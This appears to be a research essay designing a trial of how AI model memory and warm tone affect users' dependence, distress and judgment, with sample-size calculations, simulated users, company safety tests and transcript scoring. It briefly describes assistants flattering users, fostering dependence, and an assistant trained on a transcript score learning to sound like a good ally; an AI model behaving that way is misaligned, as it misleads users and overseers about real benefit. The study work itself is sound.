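Suppose a user guesses that 40 people apply for a typical office job, the assistant suggests 200, and the user changes the guess to 120. The weight the user gave the advice is (120 − 40) ÷ (200 − 40), or 0.5. Researchers would make some suggestions accurate and others badly wrong. A rise in the weight people give to good advice is a benefit, but a rise for both kinds suggests that they have stopped checking. Numerical guesses differ greatly from personal decisions, so the trial should also include a few mock decisions, though nobody has validated these as a scale. One could be whether to open an interview by apologizing for gaps in the résumé.

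Testers should measure distress at least twice to see whether it lasts. Annoyance that fades within a week is little cause for concern, but a need for contact that is just as strong a month later is more worrying. Adding a one-week diary each month to the Lubben scale would help detect smaller changes in human contact, especially if participants record whom they turned to for help with the goal.

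Wellbeing is the measure most likely to give false reassurance. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites a study in which people who were more attached to a chatbot reported greater wellbeing but had a less clear sense of who they were. Testers who measured only wellbeing would count this result as a success.

### A trial with memory and tone

The trial would randomly assign people to one of four versions of the same assistant, with memory on or off and a warm or neutral tone. A fifth group would get a written planner instead of an assistant, so that researchers could detect any change that all four versions cause. Everyone would choose a goal that takes months, such as finding a job, because the existing trials offered little opportunity to use memory.

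| Period | What participants have | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Nothing yet | All the measures that don't require an assistant |
| Months 1 to 4 | Their assigned assistant or planner | Alliance and human contact monthly; everything else at the end of month 4 |
| Month 5 | The same assistant and tone, but with memory off for everyone | Distress after one week and four weeks; goal progress |
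| Months 6 to 8 | No trial assistant | Goal progress without help, distress, human contact and wellbeing after one and three months |

In month 5, no assistant has memory, so the groups with assistants differ only in whether theirs had it before. Because the researchers assigned memory at random, any gap between these groups in distress or goal progress is an effect of having had memory and lost it. The researchers should send everyone the same notice, including people who never had memory, so that the notice can't explain the gap.

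The notes should cover both sides of each conversation, and the assistant should use them openly. Both memory versions should have identical instructions apart from the notes, so the groups should give the same ratings in the first conversation, when there are no notes yet. If they don't, something other than memory differs between the groups.

Tone is harder to isolate because a friendlier model may also be more sycophantic, as in the British trial. The researchers should first test both versions on a sycophancy benchmark and adjust them until both agree with users' mistakes equally often. The warm version should be kind and encouraging but claim no feelings.

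The researchers should pay people for completing surveys, not for using the assistant, because paying for daily conversations would make return visits meaningless as evidence. They can't stop participants from using ChatGPT outside the study, so they should ask about it every month. Before people enroll, the researchers should tell them that both memory and access will end. They should offer participants a copy of their notes afterwards and have a clinician available for anyone distressed by the loss. The warning may reduce the distress they observe, but hiding the ending from people who might be attached to the assistant would be hard to justify.

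### How to read the results

The table compares people who had memory with people who didn't.

| Measure | Benign alliance | Dependence | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and task agreement | Higher | Higher or the same | Higher | The same |
| Goal progress without the assistant | Better, and it lasts | No better, or it disappears after access ends | Better, and it lasts | The same |
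| Distress after losing memory or access | Brief or none | Still higher a month later | Still higher a month later | The same |
| Human contact | Steady or higher | Lower | Lower | The same |
| Acceptance of bad advice | No higher | Higher | Higher | The same |
| Wellbeing | Steady or higher | Could go either way | Could go either way | The same |

Testers should conclude that a user is dependent only if the user shows lasting distress and at least one sign of displacement, which could be less human contact, poorer judgment of advice or an inability to manage the goal alone. Lasting distress by itself shows attachment. The table leaves out the bond because a strong bond is compatible with any of the first three columns.

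A test could realistically find that an assistant's memory both helps and harms the same user. A job seeker might interview much better, even without the assistant, but also stop asking friends for help. Averaging benefits and harms would hide this, so researchers should report them separately.

"The same" also needs a definition, because a small trial can miss a real difference. One option is to call two results the same only if the whole 95% confidence interval for their difference lies within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. The researchers should choose this limit in advance, along with one main measure of benefit and one of harm. Limiting the main measures reduces the risk of false positives. If they tested nine independent outcomes at the 5% level and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 37%.

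### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people per group is approximately:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. For a 5% significance level z₁ is 1.96, and for 90% power (a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it is real) z₂ is 1.28. The numerator is then about 21, and halving d quadruples the number of people needed.

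| Effect (d) | People with memory, and the same number without | Total | Total needed to detect a difference of this size between memory's effects in the two tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 234 | 468 | About 1,870 |
| 0.20 | 526 | 1,052 | About 4,200 |
| 0.15 | 934 | 1,868 | About 7,470 |

An effect of 0.15 seems a sensible target, because three weeks of flattery had effects of about 0.20 and memory's effects may well be smaller. Crossing memory with tone requires no extra participants. Each of the four versions would have 467 people, so the two versions with memory would together provide the 934 needed.

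The last column is about an interaction, which here means whether memory has a bigger effect when the assistant is warm. Researchers estimate it by subtracting one difference from another. Each difference comes from only half the participants, and their errors add up, so an interaction needs four times as many people as a main effect of the same size. A trial with 1,868 people could detect an interaction of 0.30 but would probably miss one of 0.15.

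With another 467 people in the planner group, the total is 2,335. If 30% drop out, the researchers would have to enroll about 3,340. Their study would be larger than the British trial and the month-long ChatGPT trial, but on a similar scale.

Rare harms are much harder to detect. If memory doubled the share of people with severe dependence from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 3,100 people per group to detect the increase with the same power. For an increase from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, it would need about 31,500. With 934 people per group, that smaller increase would produce about one affected person without memory and two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Even if no one in the memory group became severely dependent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300.

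### Which users to compare

Averages can hide harm to a particular kind of user, but testing dozens of subgroups would produce false alarms. The User-In-Context framework, which Fabes and colleagues published in July 2026, is useful for narrowing down which subgroups to test. It adapts the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's theory that people develop within widening circles of influence, and puts the relationship between user and chatbot at the center.

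| Layer | Examples | Use in this trial |
|---|---|---|
| Inner core: the user and the assistant | Personality, past experience, what the assistant has stored | Compare lonely people with others |
| Microsystem: the immediate setting | Text or voice, private or shared use, the user's purpose | Compare people who want practical help with those who also want company |
| Mesosystem: links between settings | Use at home and work, attitudes of friends and family | Compare people who have someone else to help with the goal with those who don't |
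| Exosystem: the company's decisions | Price, content rules, model updates | Keep the same model and rules throughout |
| Macrosystem: the culture | Media coverage, attitudes toward AI | Repeat the trial in another country |
| Chronosystem: time | Number and spacing of conversations, breaches of trust | Measure it, but don't use it to form subgroups |

The framework organizes earlier research and doesn't rank the factors, so choosing these three comparisons is a judgment. The third has the best support, because the belief that nothing else could help was the strongest sign of dependence among therapy patients. Researchers would have to record all three characteristics before assigning anyone to a version. These comparisons also test interactions, so the trial could detect only fairly large differences between subgroups.

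To measure effects over time, researchers can compare the randomized groups month by month. They shouldn't compare heavy users with light users, because the assigned version can affect how much people use the assistant.

Fabes and colleagues give a good reason to test features on experienced users as well as new ones, which is that the features may not work the same way for both. A chatbot and its user adapt to each other, so by the 500th conversation the chatbot is different from what it was in the 10th, and in some ways the user is too. In their example, a chatbot gently questions a user's plan. An experienced user who treats the chatbot as a research tool finds this a helpful reality check, while a lonely newcomer to a companion chatbot feels rejected.

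### Simulated users

A language model can play the user in hundreds of conversations at little cost. Developers could test the same assistant with and without memory on the same simulated users, and script events that test the alliance. They would check whether the assistant returns to the disagreement after a user rejects a suggestion, drops the old goal when the user changes goals, encourages the user to accept a friend's offer of help, and treats the work as finished when the user gets the job they were looking for.

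Simulated users are good for testing the assistant's behavior over time, as Min and colleagues did with crises, but poor for testing attachment. A simulated user that reports feeling sad when access ends does so because of its instructions and training, and it has no family or friends to lose touch with.

Researchers could check how much simulations reveal about people by trying to reproduce a known result. In the British trial, participants became more attached to friendly models, and memory had little effect. Simulated participants should show the same pattern. If they don't, the simulation's predictions about a new memory design deserve little trust. Reproducing the pattern would be only modest evidence that the simulation is accurate, because the training data of the model playing the user may include accounts of the trial.

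### What companies test before release

OpenAI uses simulated users to test for emotional reliance. Its first test, described in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, checked whether replies broke the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The share of acceptable replies rose from about 51% to 98% after an update in October 2025.

In the newer version, a simulated user responds to the model and tries to draw it into breaking the rules, and OpenAI grades every reply instead of only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that 97.6%, 99.2%, 99.5% and 96.3% of replies from four successive models followed the rules, so the share that broke them rose from 0.5% to 3.7% with the newest model. OpenAI reports that this change was not statistically significant and that it saw no increase in rule-breaking replies during online experiments.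 The test is deliberately difficult, so the figures don't show how often models break the rules in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on the same kind of test and on a separate test of emotional reliance for users under 18. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed about as well as the models they replaced.

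OpenAI's descriptions of these tests don't mention persistent memory, so it is unclear whether memory was on. The omission is notable because OpenAI warned in 2024 that an assistant that remembers key details creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence" (quoted in AllSides, 2024). For two other risks, self-harm and violence, OpenAI also tested Astra with a safeguard that combines warning signs across a user's chats.

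The omission matters more for products that stay in touch with the user. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that handle recurring work and follow up by text message, email and Slack. The system card's appendix on dots covers security, unauthorized actions and monitoring, but reports no test of emotional reliance.

Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* concentrates instead on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. Sycophancy can contribute to dependence, but a model that doesn't flatter users could still take the place of their friends.

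The larger limitation is that these tests grade the model's replies, not what happens to the user. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental health scores show only whether the model violated a policy, when the important question is whether the response helps or harms the user. Every reply to the person who rehearses every night for five months could comply with the policy. A useful next step would be to run the existing test twice, once with memory off and once with several months of stored notes, and publish both scores.

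### Scoring alliance from transcripts

Few people will fill in a questionnaire after every conversation, so researchers have tried to estimate alliance from the text. For *CARE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 793 online counseling sessions in Chinese with 82 clients, who had filled in the short WAI afterward. The model predicts the client's rating for each of the 12 statements and gives evidence from the session to support it. They tested it only on clients whose sessions weren't in the training data.

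| How closely each matched clients' own ratings (correlation) | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counselors who led the sessions | .30 | .30 | .22 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without special training | .42 | .49 | .40 |
| CARE | .52 | .50 | .46 |

CARE did clearly better than the counselors, although on tasks it barely beat a general model. But a correlation of .50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in clients' ratings. CARE's errors are also large, with an average squared error of 1.00 for goals, 1.05 for tasks and 0.70 for the bond. The spread of the ratings suggests that guessing the average for every session would give errors of about 1.04, 1.12 and 0.86. CARE can help rank sessions, but it can't reliably predict a particular client's ratings.

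CARE's mistakes are relevant to dependence and politeness. When one client arrived late and left early but spoke politely, CARE inferred a high level of respect. It also gave too much weight to another client's praise for earlier sessions, though that client then gave minimal answers. A user who is quietly giving up on an assistant might also say positive or polite things while engaging less.

All the sessions were with human counselors, so CARE would need new validation before anyone used it on an assistant. An assistant with memory can also mention last week's rehearsal, which makes it look more attentive in the transcript, and the scoring model may give it a higher score whether or not the user cares. Training an assistant to raise its CARE score could make this worse, because the assistant might learn to sound like a good ally.

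In the proposed trial, participants would complete the WAI every month, and researchers could check a transcript score against those answers separately in the groups with and without memory. If the score matched the answers equally well in both groups, researchers could use it to estimate alliance in the weeks between questionnaires. But if the score replaced the questionnaires and correlated at .50 with users' own ratings, a true effect of 0.20 would appear as about 0.10, and the trial would need about 2,100 people per group instead of 526.

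### Monitoring after release

Only a company with millions of users can study harms that affect one person in a thousand. It can do so fairly well if it releases a new memory feature to a random half of its users first and compares them with the rest. The two groups will otherwise be alike, whereas people who choose to use memory differ in other ways from people who don't.

The company would still have to ask users about life outside the chat. It could ask a random sample of users in both halves how much contact they have with other people, how they are progressing toward their goals and how they would feel without the assistant, then repeat the questions after six months. The sample must include people who have stopped using the product.

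Automated searches of conversations can find possible cases of dependence, but if dependence is rare, most of the people they flag won't be dependent. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 users are severely dependent, and a classifier detects 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,089 people, of whom only 8% are severely dependent. The company could still compare the number of people flagged in each of the two random halves, provided that memory doesn't change how often the classifier makes mistakes. But it shouldn't assume that each flagged person is dependent, and it certainly shouldn't turn off the assistant's memory for someone because of a flag.
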